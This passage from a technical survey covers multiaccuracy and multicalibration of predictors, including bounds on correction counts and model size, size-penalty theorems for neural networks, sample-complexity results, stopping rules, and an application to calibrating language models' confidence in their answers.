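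This predictor is perfectly multiaccurate, so a multiaccuracy loop that starts from it would make no corrections. Yet half the people with a prediction of 1 have the outcome, the same share as among people with a prediction of 0. No function of its predictions can therefore guess the outcome better than a coin flip, whereas the first feature alone predicts it correctly 75% of the time, a correlation of 1/2. The predictor's squared loss is 0.5, twice that of predicting 1/2 for everyone.

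Casacuberta and colleagues prove that multiaccuracy starts to help exactly when some function in C has a correlation above 1/2 with the outcomes. If that correlation is a, then for any perfectly multiaccurate f, the function 2f − 1 has a correlation of at least 2a − 1 with the outcomes. When all the values are 0 or 1, the bound follows from counting disagreements. The function from C disagrees with the outcomes for (1 − a)/2 of people. By multiaccuracy, it has the same correlation with f, so it disagrees with f for at most the same share. So f and the outcomes disagree for at most 1 − a of people, and this bound is better than guessing only if a is above 1/2. For example, if membership in a group matches the outcome for 90% of people, a is 0.8, and a perfectly multiaccurate 0-or-1 predictor is right for at least 80%.

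### Adding calibration over the whole population

The useless predictor fails the simplest calibration check, because the outcome rate is 1/2 both among people it predicts 0 for and among people it predicts 1 for. Recalibrating it changes every prediction to 1/2 and lowers squared loss from 0.5 to 0.25. The predictor is then no longer multiaccurate, since it predicts 1/2 for people with a yes for both of the first two features, all of whom have the outcome. Correcting the groups gives predictions of 1 when the first two features are both yes, 0 when they are both no, and 1/2 when they differ. The loss is now 0.125, and the predictor is both multiaccurate and calibrated overall.

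Casacuberta and colleagues prove that this combination, calibrated multiaccuracy, is always enough to match the best function in C. If both errors are at most ε, the sign of f − 1/2 has a correlation within 4ε of the best. The proof is essentially the two-part argument for Theorem 4.4. The first part uses only calibration over the whole population, and the second uses only the right average for each group, so neither needs calibration within groups. Calibrated multiaccuracy is therefore also as hard as agnostic learning in the worst case. The number of calls to the learner grows only as 1/τ², as it does for multiaccuracy alone, and standard regression and calibration software is enough to implement calibrated multiaccuracy.

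It does not provide calibration within groups. Suppose f predicts 0.3 for half the population and 0.7 for the other half, and a group G contains half of the people with each prediction. Inside G, the true probability is 0.5 for everyone. Outside G, it is 0.1 for people with a prediction of 0.3 and 0.9 for people with a prediction of 0.7. The predictor is calibrated over the whole population, and its average is right both on G and outside it. But members of G have the same true probability whether their prediction is 0.3 or 0.7, so a lender with a cutoff at 0.5 would reject half of them for no reason. A search for multicalibration on G and the whole population finds this error. If it starts with G, it corrects every prediction to the true probability and lowers squared loss by 0.04.

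## What the corrections add to the model and what they buy

Every correction adds a rule to the deployed predictor, so a long run produces a larger and slower model. Each correction also reduces squared loss by at least a minimum amount, which limits how long a run can be.

### Counting the corrections

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* gives a minimum gain of mα²/16 for correcting a category with a share m of the population, which is α³λγ/16 for the smallest category the procedure may correct. Dividing the starting predictor's excess squared error by this amount gives an upper limit on the number of corrections. If the starting predictor is the constant 1/2, its excess is at most 1/4, so the limit is 4/(α³λγ). This is O(1/(α³λγ)), or O(1/(α⁴γ)) if λ = α.

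With α = λ = γ = 0.1, the printed guarantee is a gain of at least 0.000000625 per correction. An algebra error in the proof makes this figure a third of the true minimum, so the correct limits are a third of those calculated from it.

| Starting predictor | Excess squared error | Limit from the printed gain | Limit from the correct gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 1/2 | at most 0.25 | 400,000 | 133,333 |
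| A fairly accurate base model | 0.01 | 16,000 | 5,333 |

These limits apply to the predictor before the final averaging, which weakens the tolerance from α to α + λ. To end with a tolerance of 0.1, we must run the procedure with α = λ = 0.05, and the limits become 16 times as high.

Real runs should be much shorter than the limit. To reach it, every correction would have to apply to a category of the smallest allowed size, with the smallest bias that can trigger a correction and the largest allowed error in the estimate, and the corrections together would have to remove all of the excess error. In the four-cell example, the excess squared error of f0 is 0.04 and the smallest group holds half the population. With α = 0.05 and λ = 0.1, even the limit calculated from the correct gain is about 34,000 corrections, but the run took four. The smallest category allowed there holds 0.25% of the population,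 but the corrected categories held a quarter or a half, with biases of 0.1 or 0.2. Each correction reduced the squared error by at least 0.005, and at that rate at most eight corrections would remove the excess of 0.04.

We can also set the minimum gain directly by correcting a category only if its share times its squared bias, mν², exceeds 0.0001. If the excess starts at 0.01 and the estimates are accurate, the run makes at most 100 corrections. When it stops, the bias is at most 0.032 for a category with 10% of the population, 0.1 for one with 1%, and 0.32 for one with 0.1%. The model is much smaller, but the guarantee for small categories is weaker.

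Multiaccuracy needs far fewer corrections than multicalibration because each correction covers a whole group rather than a level set within it. Each correction reduces squared loss by at least 3α²γ/16, so with α = γ = 0.1, a run that starts from the constant prediction 1/2 makes at most 1,333 corrections.

### The size of the corrected predictor

Suppose each group has a circuit of size s that decides membership, and predictions have b bits. Each correction adds one copy of the group's circuit and a number of gates proportional to b. Multiplying by the number of corrections gives a total circuit size of O((s + b)/(α⁴γ)), which is Theorem 3.12 in the same paper. Theorem 1 leaves out b and states the bound as O(s/(α⁴γ)). The proof of Theorem 3.12 ends with O(α⁴γ), a misprint for O(1/(α⁴γ)).

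This bound does not depend on the number of groups in C or the complexity of p*. Take again the 63 million groups defined by combining four of 100 yes/no features. We can store a correction for such a group in about nine bytes: four for the features and their required values, one for the interval and four for the shift. Even 400,000 corrections would take up only 3.6 megabytes.

The number of groups does not matter here because the procedure distinguishes between people only when doing so lowers squared loss by a minimum amount, which can happen only a limited number of times. Another way to satisfy multicalibration is to divide the population into all the intersections of the groups and give each intersection its average outcome. But 50 overlapping groups can have 2⁵⁰ intersections, about 10¹⁵, and most of them would contain nobody in the calibration sample.

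If C is small, the circuit can be smaller than the theorem's bound. Group membership does not depend on the current prediction, so we can test each group once per person and reuse the answer in every correction for that group. With 50 groups, the predictor needs at most 50 membership tests per person, however many corrections it contains.

Starting from f0 adds the size of f0 once. The final predictor's size is harder to bound if we start from 1/2 and add the level sets of f0 to C. Theorem 5.1 takes this second approach and states the same bound, O(s/(α⁴γ)), where s now also covers the circuit for f0. However, its proof includes level sets with as little as an α² share of the population. If γ is larger than α², these level sets are the smallest groups in the collection, and Theorem 3.12 gives only O(s/α⁶). With α = γ = 0.1, this is ten times the stated bound.

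### How many group tests are necessary

For multiaccuracy, the number of corrections is close to the best possible. *Supersimulators* (Dwork and Tankala, 2025) restates the 2009 result of Trevisan and colleagues that, for circuit tests of size s and tolerance ε, some multiaccurate predictor has size O(s/ε²). It also cites a proof that any multiaccurate predictor that uses the tests as black boxes, running them without exploiting how they work, must use at least on the order of 1/ε² of them.

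The sources disagree about how many group tests multicalibration requires. Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan (2023), in *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration*, describe a multicalibrated predictor as a division of the population into O(1/ε) parts, each with a single prediction. Within every part that is not too small, no test has an average correlation above ε with the residual. In their informal statement of the theorem, they claim that O(1/ε²) group tests are enough to compute the division. But Dwork and Tankala write that all known constructions need more, for example 1/ε⁴ if the condition has to hold for all but an ε share of the population.

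The gain formula supports the higher figure. With 1/ε parts, we can ignore those with less than an ε² share, because together they hold at most an ε share of the population. In a part with an ε² share, correcting a correlation of ε lowers squared loss by at least ε² · ε² = ε⁴, so by the usual count there can be on the order of 1/ε⁴ corrections. For ε = 0.1, this means 10,000 tests instead of 100, ignoring constants. The original definition adds a factor of 1/γ because it measures bias relative to the size of each group.

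### The conflict within a fixed model class

A corrected predictor has a lower loss than f0, but it may not belong to the same class of models. If f0 already has the lowest loss in its class, any corrected predictor must lie outside it, so anyone who has to stay in the class must choose between low loss and calibration.

Logistic regression is the standard example. In their paper on proper losses, Błasiok and colleagues cite a claim from the user guide of the software library scikit-learn that logistic regression is well calibrated by default because it directly optimises log loss. This is false in general, as their example with one feature x shows. In the half of the population with the outcome, x is spread evenly between −1 and 3, and in the half without it, x is spread evenly between −3 and 1. The true probability of the outcome is therefore 0 for x below −1, 1/2 for x between −1 and 1,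 and 1 for x above 1.

The logistic regression with the lowest log loss is approximately f(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−1.45x)). Its predictions rise from 0.19 to 0.81 between x = −1 and x = 1, although everyone in that range has the same true probability. Just above 1, it predicts 0.81 for people who are certain to have the outcome.

| Predictor | Log loss | ECE | A logistic regression on x? |
|---|---|---|---|
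| Constant 1/2 | 0.693 | 0 | Yes |
| Lowest-loss logistic regression | 0.424 | 0.12 | Yes |
| The same model after recalibration | 0.347 | 0 | No |

The class contains a perfectly calibrated predictor, the constant 1/2, but its loss is much higher. Recalibration improves both loss and calibration, but it produces a function with three flat steps, which no logistic regression on x can represent.

Decision trees avoid this conflict. Recalibrating a tree changes only the predictions at its leaves, so the tree with the lowest loss for its size is already calibrated over the whole population. But it may not be multicalibrated. The four-cell example can illustrate this, using trees that can split on membership in A or in B.

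| Splits | A and B | A only | B only | Neither | Lowest squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.22 |

When the tree splits only on A, the average outcome is 0.6 among people with a prediction of 0.6, and 0.4 among people with a prediction of 0.4. But the members of B with a prediction of 0.6 have an average outcome of 0.8. Fixing this takes a second split, so no tree with one split can have both the lowest loss and multicalibration on A and B. With two splits, the tree with the lowest loss is multicalibrated on A, B and the whole population.

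### Why most sizes are free of the conflict

The theorem of Błasiok and colleagues on neural networks shows that the conflict also disappears at most network sizes. It was already clear that minimising loss is enough if the class contains p*, but real model classes rarely do. There was reason to doubt a more general result, because a multicalibrated predictor competes with simple models based on C under many losses, and minimising just one loss seemed unlikely to produce such a predictor.

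Suppose a network of k nodes can compute each test, and let K = k + 2 be the number of nodes that one correction adds. Let L(n) be the lowest squared loss that any network of n nodes can achieve, and choose a small number g. By the theorem, for all but at most K/g sizes n, every network of n nodes whose loss is within ε of L(n) is multicalibrated with tolerance √(g + ε).

The proof has two parts. The first bounds the number of sizes at which extra nodes would help a lot. A size n is unlucky if L(n) − L(n + K) is greater than g. Two different sizes with the same remainder after division by K are at least K apart, so the drops in L from n to n + K for such sizes do not overlap. Since L(n) never rises with n and stays between 0 and 1, the drops for each remainder total at most 1. Each remainder therefore has at most 1/g unlucky sizes, and there are K remainders, so there are at most K/g unlucky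 sizes in total.

The second part shows that if a network f has a size n that is not unlucky and a loss of at most L(n) + ε, then no test has a correlation above √(g + ε) with its residual. If a test has correlation κ with the residual, correcting f with this test gives a network of n + K nodes whose loss is at most L(n) + ε − κ². This loss is at least L(n + K), which is at least L(n) − g because n is not unlucky. So κ² is at most g + ε.

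The factor K appears because a single large drop in the lowest loss makes many sizes unlucky. If the drop is at 1,000 nodes and K is 102, every size from 898 to 999 is unlucky, since adding 102 nodes would bring the network to at least 1,000.

The only property of neural networks the argument uses is that correcting a network produces another network with a limited number of extra nodes. The same theorem holds for any sequence of model classes in which each class contains the previous one and a correction moves a model at most K classes up.

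### How strong the guarantee is

For tests with 100 nodes and g = 0.0001, at most 1.02 million sizes are unlucky. If we chose a size at random from the first 100 million, the chance of picking an unlucky one would be at most about 1%. Błasiok and colleagues argue that the choice of size in practice is random enough to make unlucky sizes unlikely.

But the tolerance in this case is 0.01 at best, and it applies to a category's share times its bias, so a category with 1% of the population can have any bias. To match the original definition with α = λ = γ = 0.1, we need a tolerance of α²λγ = 0.0001, so g must be 10⁻⁸. The theorem then allows 10.2 billion unlucky sizes, and the network's loss must be within about 10⁻⁸ of the lowest possible.

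The bound on the number of unlucky sizes is tighter once a network is accurate, for the same reason that a good base predictor needs fewer corrections. If the best network of some size has an excess squared error of 0.01, the drops in error at all larger sizes add up to at most 0.01 instead of 1, so at most K/(100g) of those sizes are unlucky.

Dwork and Tankala use the same idea to obtain predictors that pass tests much larger than themselves. For inputs made of yes/no features, they prove that there is always a predictor of some size s that is multiaccurate against every test of size up to s¹⁰⁰. Tests this large can contain a copy of the predictor, so they include tests on its level sets. This does not contradict the lower bound on the number of tests, because the right s depends on the unknown p* and the predictor need not use the tests as black boxes. The result has little practical use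 because, for a tolerance of 0.1, the guaranteed upper limit on s is the number of features raised to a power with hundreds of digits.

### Adding a penalty for size

Instead of hoping to avoid an unlucky size, we can let the training objective choose the size. Błasiok and colleagues add a penalty of g/K per node and minimise

squared loss + gn/K

over all sizes n and all networks of each size. A network f that comes within ε of the minimum is then always multicalibrated with a tolerance of √(g + ε).

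The proof compares f with the best network that has K more nodes. The larger network's penalty is exactly g higher, so the loss of f is at most L(n + K) + g + ε. Correcting f with a test of correlation κ would lower its loss by κ² and give a network with n + K nodes, so κ² is again at most g + ε. We can always keep the network to at most K/g nodes, because a larger one would have a penalty above 1, while a network with no nodes has no penalty and a loss of at most 1. With K = 102 and g = 0.0001, the limit is 1.02 million nodes.

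The trees for the four-cell example show how the penalty skips unlucky sizes. With a penalty q per split, the totals for zero, one and two splits are 0.25, 0.24 + q and 0.22 + 2q. One split is never the best choice, because its total is higher than the average of the other two, 0.235 + q. If q is below 0.015, two splits give the lowest total, and the tree is multicalibrated. If q is above 0.015, zero splits give the lowest total, and the tree predicts 0.5 for everyone. This leaves a correlation of 0.05 between the residual and membership in A. The square of that correlation, 0.0025, is less than q, so the remaining violation is too small to justify another split.

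Błasiok and colleagues note that larger networks cost more to run, so a company that weighs accuracy against running costs may already be penalising size in a similar way.

### A matching lower bound for juntas

We cannot greatly reduce the number of unlucky sizes using only the fact that corrections add a limited amount of size. Błasiok and colleagues prove this for juntas, functions that depend on only a few of the input features. Here a predictor's size n is the number of features it uses, and each test uses k features. A predictor corrected with a test uses at most n + k features, so the general theorem applies. At all but k/g sizes, the predictor with the lowest loss is multiaccurate with a tolerance of √g.

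For the lower bound, suppose each person has an odd number m of independent features, each equally likely to be −1 or +1. The outcome is 1 if the majority of the features are +1. For any predictor that ignores at least k features, with k odd, let the test be the majority value of k of the ignored features. This test is independent of the prediction, and its correlation with the outcome is greater than (1/π)√(k/m), so its correlation with the residual is too.

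Every predictor that uses at most m − k features has this violation, whether or not it has the lowest loss. With m = 101 and k = 1, a predictor that uses 100 of the features has a correlation of about 0.04 with the one it leaves out. At a tolerance of 0.0317, all 101 sizes from 0 to 100 fail. The upper bound at this tolerance is about 1,000 sizes, roughly ten times as many. In general, Błasiok and colleagues prove that at least k/(6π²g) sizes can fail, which is within a constant factor of about 59 of the upper bound, k/g.

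The failing sizes in this example form one continuous range, so a small random change in size would not help a predictor in the middle of it. But the example does not show that neural networks have as many failing sizes, because a network with two nodes can compute the majority exactly by adding up the features and clipping the result to the range from 0 to 1. A better theorem for neural networks may exist, but its proof would have to use more of what networks can represent.

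### What this means for training

The theorem requires the network's loss to be close to the lowest possible, but gradient descent, the standard training method, has no general guarantee of achieving this. Błasiok and colleagues state that their results do not apply to gradient descent, and warn against concluding that "fairness comes for free from optimizing neural networks". They also give no guidance on how to choose k, and the network may have to be much larger than the tests.

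A finite training set creates another gap. Minimising training loss is enough if every network in the class has a training loss close to its population loss, but the known guarantees of this are too loose for large networks. The theorem is closest to practice when training passes through the data only once, because every step then uses new examples from the population. In their paper on proper losses, Błasiok and colleagues suggest that this gap explains why an earlier generation of image classifiers was poorly calibrated. Those networks fitted small datasets almost perfectly, so their training loss was near its minimum while their loss on new images was not.

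*Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* replaces the assumption about sizes with one that can be tested. The method corrects f0 in one step by fitting a sum of small decision trees that use f0's predictions and the group memberships. The check is to repeat the step on the corrected predictor and measure how much further squared loss falls. If this drop plus the loss added by rounding the predictions for measurement is at most ε, the worst-group ECE is at most √ε. For example, a total of 0.0001 guarantees an error of at most 0.01. The proof assumes that each step finds the best possible sum of trees and that the loss over the whole population is known.

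It is an open question whether any class of models has all the desired properties. Linear models are easy to fit, but they cannot incorporate corrections or express a category such as "members of S with a prediction of 0.1". Decision trees can do both, but no known algorithm is guaranteed to efficiently find the tree with the lowest squared loss. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that a class with all these properties may even be provably impossible.

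## How much data the corrections need and when to stop

A correction lowers squared loss over the population only if the shift has the right sign and is less than twice the true bias. The procedure has to estimate that bias from a limited calibration sample. A single estimate needs few outcomes, but the procedure makes hundreds of estimates from the same sample, and each result affects which averages it estimates next.

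### Why reusing the sample is risky

If we know in advance which averages we need, we can estimate them all from one sample. The chance that a sample average is far from the population average falls exponentially as the sample grows. A union bound adds up these chances, so the necessary sample size grows only with the logarithm of the number of averages. This works for multiaccuracy, which needs averages over whole groups that never change. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* shows that about log|C|/(α²γ) labelled examples are enough for multiaccuracy.

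Multicalibration requires averages over categories, and every correction moves people between level sets. The categories that exist after the first correction therefore depend on the outcomes in the sample, so we cannot list them beforehand and apply the union bound.

Suppose a sample of 1,000 people has 101 yes/no features, and every feature and every outcome is an independent coin flip. By chance, one value of each feature will usually have a higher outcome rate in the sample than the other, about 51.3% on average. Suppose also that everyone's prediction starts at 0.5 and, for each feature, is raised slightly for people with the higher-rate value and lowered by the same amount for the rest. Among people who end up above 0.5, about 60% have the outcome in the sample, but only 50% do in the population. For 500 people chosen in advance, a gap this large would be about 4.5 standard errors,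 which happens roughly once in 100,000 samples. It is normal here because outcome rates measured on the same sample determined who is in the group.

We could avoid the problem by collecting a fresh sample for every correction, but this would take an enormous amount of data.

### The guess-and-check oracle

The paper's remedy is a guess-and-check oracle, the restricted access to outcomes described earlier. The oracle confirms the procedure's guess if it is close and returns a number only if the guess is clearly wrong.

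A tick leaves the predictor unchanged, so it has almost no influence on later questions. A numerical answer changes the predictor, but the limit on corrections allows at most on the order of 1/(α³λγ) such answers in a run, while the number of ticks can be larger by a factor of |C|/λ. In the coin-flip example with a tolerance of 0.1, the guess of 0.5 would get a tick for every feature, and the misleading set would never form.

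The oracle is also differentially private, which means that replacing one person's record barely changes the probability of any sequence of answers. To achieve this, it adds random noise when it compares the guess with the sample average and again when it returns a number. The noise is there to prevent overfitting rather than to protect confidentiality. If no single outcome has much influence on the answers, the procedure cannot tailor its next category to the chance outcomes of particular people in the sample. The sample average in that category therefore stays close to the population average, even though earlier answers determined the category.

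The table below compares the data requirements. Each entry omits factors of log|C| and an unspecified constant, and β = αλγ is the smallest share a category can have and still count.

| How we use the outcomes | Labelled examples | With λ = α | At α = λ = γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All categories known in advance | 1/(α²β) | 1/(α⁴γ) | 100,000 |
| Guess-and-check oracle | 1/(α^(5/2)β^(3/2)) | 1/(α^(11/2)γ^(3/2)) | 10 million |
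| Fresh sample for every correction | 1/(α⁴β²) | 1/(α⁸γ²) | 10 billion |
| The paper's naive estimate | – | 1/(α⁶γ⁶) | 1 trillion |

The second row gives the bound from Theorem 2, log|C|/(α^(11/2)γ^(3/2)). The introduction to the paper's Section 3.2 lists 5/2 and 3/2 as the exponents of α and γ, but they are the exponents of α and β. The oracle needs √(1/(αβ)) times as much data as would be needed if all the categories were known in advance, a factor of 100 here.

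The naive estimate assumes 1/(α⁴γ⁴) rounds, each using 1/(α²γ²) fresh examples. Even this would not be enough for small categories, because it allows an error of αγ, or 0.01, in the product of a category's share and its average outcome, while the smallest category's share is only 0.001.

For the 63 million groups defined by four of 100 features, log|C| is about 18, so the sample size in the second row becomes 180 million. This is the number the worst-case guarantee requires, and few people who post-process a predictor have that much data.

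### The optimum as of 2026

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* expresses earlier results in terms of ε, the target for worst-group ECE. The original procedure needs about ε⁻⁷ examples, because α and γ must both be of order ε and the exponents 11/2 and 3/2 add up to 7. Randomised methods from 2022 and 2023 need about ε⁻⁴. The paper proves that the optimum is about ε⁻³, up to logarithmic factors, when the number of groups may grow as a power of 1/ε. For ε = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms, these rates give 10 million, 10,000 and 1,000 examples.

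The method that needs about ε⁻³ examples goes through them one at a time and updates its prediction rule after each. The final predictor picks one of these rules at random for each person. If the rules use K different prediction values and there are n examples, rounding adds an error of about 1/K and chance adds about √(K/n). Both errors are about ε when K is 1/ε and n is ε⁻³.

For a fixed number of groups, on the order of ε⁻² examples are enough. The |C| groups divide the population into at most 2^|C| cells, and predicting the average outcome in each cell takes about 2^|C|/ε² examples. At ε = 0.01, this approach needs less data than the general method for up to about six groups, since 2⁶ = 64 is below 1/ε = 100. With 20 groups, it would need about 10,000 times as much data as the general method.

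### Why ε⁻³ examples are necessary

Calibration over the whole population is much easier, because predicting the overall average for everyone achieves it. The lower bound uses groups that rule out such shortcuts.

Suppose there are m equally common types of people, where m is about 1/ε. The true probability rises from each type to the next like a staircase, but the exact height of each step depends on a secret code. Each bit of the code moves a step up or down by an amount of order 1/m. The argument then has three parts:

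- Because the staircase always rises, any prediction v is too high for all types below some point and too low for all types above it. Groups that separate low types from high types keep these errors from cancelling. A few groups, only a power of log m, can approximate every such split. For this staircase, a predictor with a low multicalibration error is therefore close to the true probabilities on average.
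- Any two codes in the collection differ in many places. A predictor whose average error is well below 1/m is therefore closer to the true staircase than to any other, and reveals the whole code.
- Telling apart two probabilities that differ by 1/m takes about m² outcomes. With m types, this makes m³ outcomes in total, or about ε⁻³.

The formal proof replaces the last part with Fano's inequality, which limits how reliably anyone can identify one of many codes from limited information. At ε = 0.01, ignoring logarithms, 100 types each need 10,000 outcomes, or a million in all. Real data may need far fewer outcomes, since the true probabilities need not be set by a hidden code.

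### The same rate without random predictions

A randomised predictor can give different scores to two applicants with identical features. Deterministic predictors avoid this, but until 2026 the best method for producing one needed about ε⁻⁶ examples. Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, reduced this to about (1/ε + log|C|)/ε², which matches the optimum for randomised predictors up to logarithmic factors.

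Fixing a random predictor's choices in advance can make it miscalibrated. Suppose half the population is of type a and never has the outcome, and the other half is of type b and always has it. For type a, the predictor says 1/3 with probability 2/3, and 2/3 otherwise. For type b, these probabilities are reversed. Among people with the prediction 1/3, one third are of type b, so the predictor is perfectly calibrated there, and the same holds at 2/3. But any fixed choice between 1/3 and 2/3 for each type has an ECE of at least 1/6. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* points out that averaging the random predictions is no better. The averages are 4/9 for type a and 5/9 for type b, which gives an ECE of 4/9.

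The problem comes from combinations of features that many people share. The fixed choices average out over the population if every combination is rare, and we can estimate a combination's outcome rate directly if it is common enough. At ε = 0.01, with about a million examples, fixing the choices is safe for combinations rarer than about one in a million. Direct estimates are accurate enough for those more common than about one in a hundred, but neither method works for combinations between these two frequencies.

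Noarov and Roth use one method for all combinations, common or rare, which splits the sample into three parts. The first part gives a confidence interval for the outcome rate of each combination, narrow for common ones and the whole range from 0 to 1 for rare ones. The second is used to train a randomised predictor whose predictions must be near these intervals, so they vary less for more common combinations. The third is used to divide the remaining combinations into small cells, and everyone in a cell shares one random draw, which is made once and kept.

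This method learns a predictor from scratch, so the guarantee that each correction to f0 lowers squared loss does not apply. We can still limit any increase over f0's loss by including in C the constant weight 1 and f0, treated as a fractional group membership. If the worst-group ECE is ε, the residual's correlations with f and f0 are then each at most ε. By the expansion used earlier to compare f with f0, the squared loss of f is at most 4ε above that of f0.

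### Less data for calibrated multiaccuracy

Calibrated multiaccuracy requires a predictor to have the right average on each group but to be calibrated only over the whole population. In November 2026, Lu and colleagues determined how much data it needs. The next table gives the dominant term in each rate when there are few groups, ignoring logarithmic factors. Every rate also includes a log|C|/ε² term.

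| Target | Predictor | Labelled examples | At ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated multiaccuracy | Randomised | ε^(−5/2) | 100,000 |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy | Fixed | (log\|C\|)^(1/3) ε^(−8/3) | 215,000 × (log\|C\|)^(1/3) |
| Multicalibration | Either | ε⁻³ | 1 million |

Randomisation reduces the error from rounding scores to a grid. Suppose the grid includes 0.3 and 0.4, and a person's score is 0.34. The randomised method predicts 0.4 with probability 40% and 0.3 otherwise, so the average prediction is still 0.34 and multiaccuracy is unaffected. If we choose the grid carefully, the calibration errors from neighbouring grid points largely cancel. With m grid points, the remaining error is about 1/m² instead of 1/m, so reaching an error of ε takes only m = ε^(−1/2) grid points and m/ε² examples.

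The method for fixed predictions can take exponential time, so its rate is achievable in principle but not practical at scale. The advantage over multicalibration also disappears for very large collections, because all three rates are about ε⁻³ once log|C| is about 1/ε.

### Splitting the data and choosing the settings

The theory gives rates without usable constants, so in practice we need separate data for four tasks: training f0, finding and sizing the corrections, deciding when to stop, and testing the final predictor. Reusing the training data for corrections is particularly risky because a model that has memorised its training outcomes has residuals near zero on them. The procedure then finds nothing to correct, however biased the model is on new people.

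If data is scarce, we can rotate which part we use for calibration. Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring multi-calibration*, do this for ordinary recalibration. They train a model on four fifths of the data and calibrate it on the remaining fifth, repeat this for each fifth, and average the five predictors. Squared loss is convex, so the loss of the average is at most the average of the five losses. But an average of calibrated predictors need not be calibrated, so we should check the average separately.

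The minimum category size should depend on the size of the calibration sample. With α = λ = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, the formula αλγ allows categories as small as one in 2,000 people. In a sample of 10,000, such a category has about five members, and the standard error of its average outcome can be 0.22. A minimum share of 1% gives at least 100 members and a standard error of at most 0.05. To estimate the average outcome in a category of one in 2,000 people to within α/4 = 0.025 with 95% confidence, we would need about 1,500 members, which requires a sample of about three million labelled people.

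A correction reduces squared error on average only if the category's true bias is larger than one standard error. By the gain formula, a shift that misses the true bias ν by η reduces squared error in the category by ν² − η². For a category with n members in the sample and an outcome rate of r, the average of η² is r(1 − r)/n, the squared standard error. The observed bias has to be larger than one standard error because chance inflates it, and for a single category chosen in advance, the break-even point is about 1.4 standard errors. If we search 500 independent categories with no bias, there is a 74% chance that at least one appears biased by more than three standard errors.

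Choosing λ involves a similar trade-off, because narrower intervals leave fewer people in each category. Balancing 1/K against √(K/n) suggests starting with about n^(1/3) intervals, which is 10 for 1,000 examples or 20 for 8,000. For small groups, n should be the size of the group, not the whole sample.

### When to stop

We cannot use loss on the calibration sample to decide when to stop, because every exact correction lowers it. Suppose f0 predicts 0.5 for everyone, and everyone's true probability is 0.5. The sample has 500 people in 20 separate groups of 25, and we correct every group to its sample average. On average, squared loss on the sample falls from 0.25 to 0.24, while squared loss over the population rises from 0.25 to 0.26.

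In *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024) stop when squared loss on held-out validation data no longer falls, or when the procedure selects a set with too few people. Both rules leave some violations uncorrected, so a run that ends early does not have the full multicalibration guarantee.

Validation loss is noisy too. For predictions near 0.5, a correction of size δ in a category with n validation members lowers the loss by about δ√n standard errors. With δ = 0.1 and 100 members, this is one standard error, so a correct update appears to raise the loss about 16% of the time. A gain of two standard errors would require 400 members. It is therefore safer to continue for several more corrections after the first apparent rise, and then return to the predictor with the lowest validation loss. Selecting the lowest loss makes it a slightly optimistic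 estimate, which is one reason to keep a separate test set.

### A weaker condition that overfits less

An alternative to stopping early is to ask for less. Degree-2 multicalibration, from *Low-Degree Multicalibration*, requires two averages to be close to zero for each group function c:

E[c(x)(y − f(x))] and E[c(x)f(x)(y − f(x))]

The first is multiaccuracy. The second uses the prediction as a weight, so it needs no level sets. If both averages are exactly zero, the predictions in a group cannot vary more than the true probabilities do. Replacing y with p* in the second average gives E[cf²] = E[cfp*]. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the right-hand side is at most the square root of E[cf²]E[cp*²], so E[cf²] is at most E[cp*²]. Since f and p* also have the same mean in the group, f has no more variance than p*. If everyone in the group has the same true probability, f must give them all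 the same prediction.

The paper's upper bounds on the data needed for the degree-2 guarantee grow as 1/α⁴ for degree-2 multicalibration and 1/α⁸ for full multicalibration. Even at α = 0.25, these rates differ by a factor of 256. The true gap may be smaller, since these are only upper bounds.

The 2022 paper reports a test of this with a few thousand examples. So that the true probabilities would be known, the experiment used the predictions of a neural network fitted to US census data on income as the truth. A second model generated new people, and the first supplied their outcomes. Another network was then pretrained and post-processed for multiaccuracy, degree-2 multicalibration or full multicalibration, on five random datasets.

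All three methods reduced the multiaccuracy error on the training data, but under full multicalibration the error on test data soon rose again. Degree-2 multicalibration kept the test error low and also reduced the excess variance of the predictions, which multiaccuracy alone did not do. The experiment used one partly synthetic dataset, and the paper notes that full multicalibration needs careful regularisation, such as early stopping. The experiment therefore shows that an unrestricted run can easily overfit, but it does not show how well a carefully stopped run can perform.

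### Correcting larger, one-sided sets

Detommaso and colleagues also target multicalibration, but they correct larger sets: all members of a group with predictions up to p, or all those with predictions of at least p, rather than only those with predictions near p. If the average residual is zero on every such set, it is also zero on every interval of predictions, because an interval is the difference between two one-sided sets. The two conditions are therefore equivalent when calibration is exact.

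Checking one-sided sets is not equivalent to checking level sets when a tolerance is allowed, because a one-sided set can average a bias in the middle of the range with level sets that have none. Suppose a group has equal numbers of people in ten level sets, and only the fifth has a bias, of 0.2. The smallest one-sided set that contains it covers half the group and has an average bias of 0.04. Shifting that whole set by 0.04 lowers squared loss by only 20% as much as correcting the fifth level set alone. One-sided sets work better if neighbouring level sets have similar biases, since one correction then fixes several of them with a more reliable estimate.

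Predictions can vary widely within a one-sided set, so shifting them all by the same amount may fit poorly. The method instead multiplies their log-odds by one number and adds another, choosing both to minimise squared loss in the set. The choices include leaving the predictions unchanged, so before rounding this step cannot raise squared loss on the calibration sample.

Detommaso and colleagues applied this to language models to predict whether a model's answer to a question is correct. The base predictor was the probability the model assigned to "True" when prompted to judge its own answer. The table shows squared loss on three of their six question sets, averaged over four models.

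| Method | BigBench | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.324 | 0.305 | 0.476 |
| Plain procedure | 0.259 | 0.252 | 0.305 |
| One log-odds fit for everyone, no groups | 0.246 | 0.228 | 0.204 |
| One-sided sets with early stopping | 0.242 | 0.225 | 0.202 |

On all six question sets, the plain procedure lowered the loss but did worse than a two-parameter fit with no groups. The improved version did best of the four on these three sets, though only slightly better than the two-parameter fit. It combines one-sided sets, log-odds fits and two stopping rules, so these figures do not show how much each contributed.

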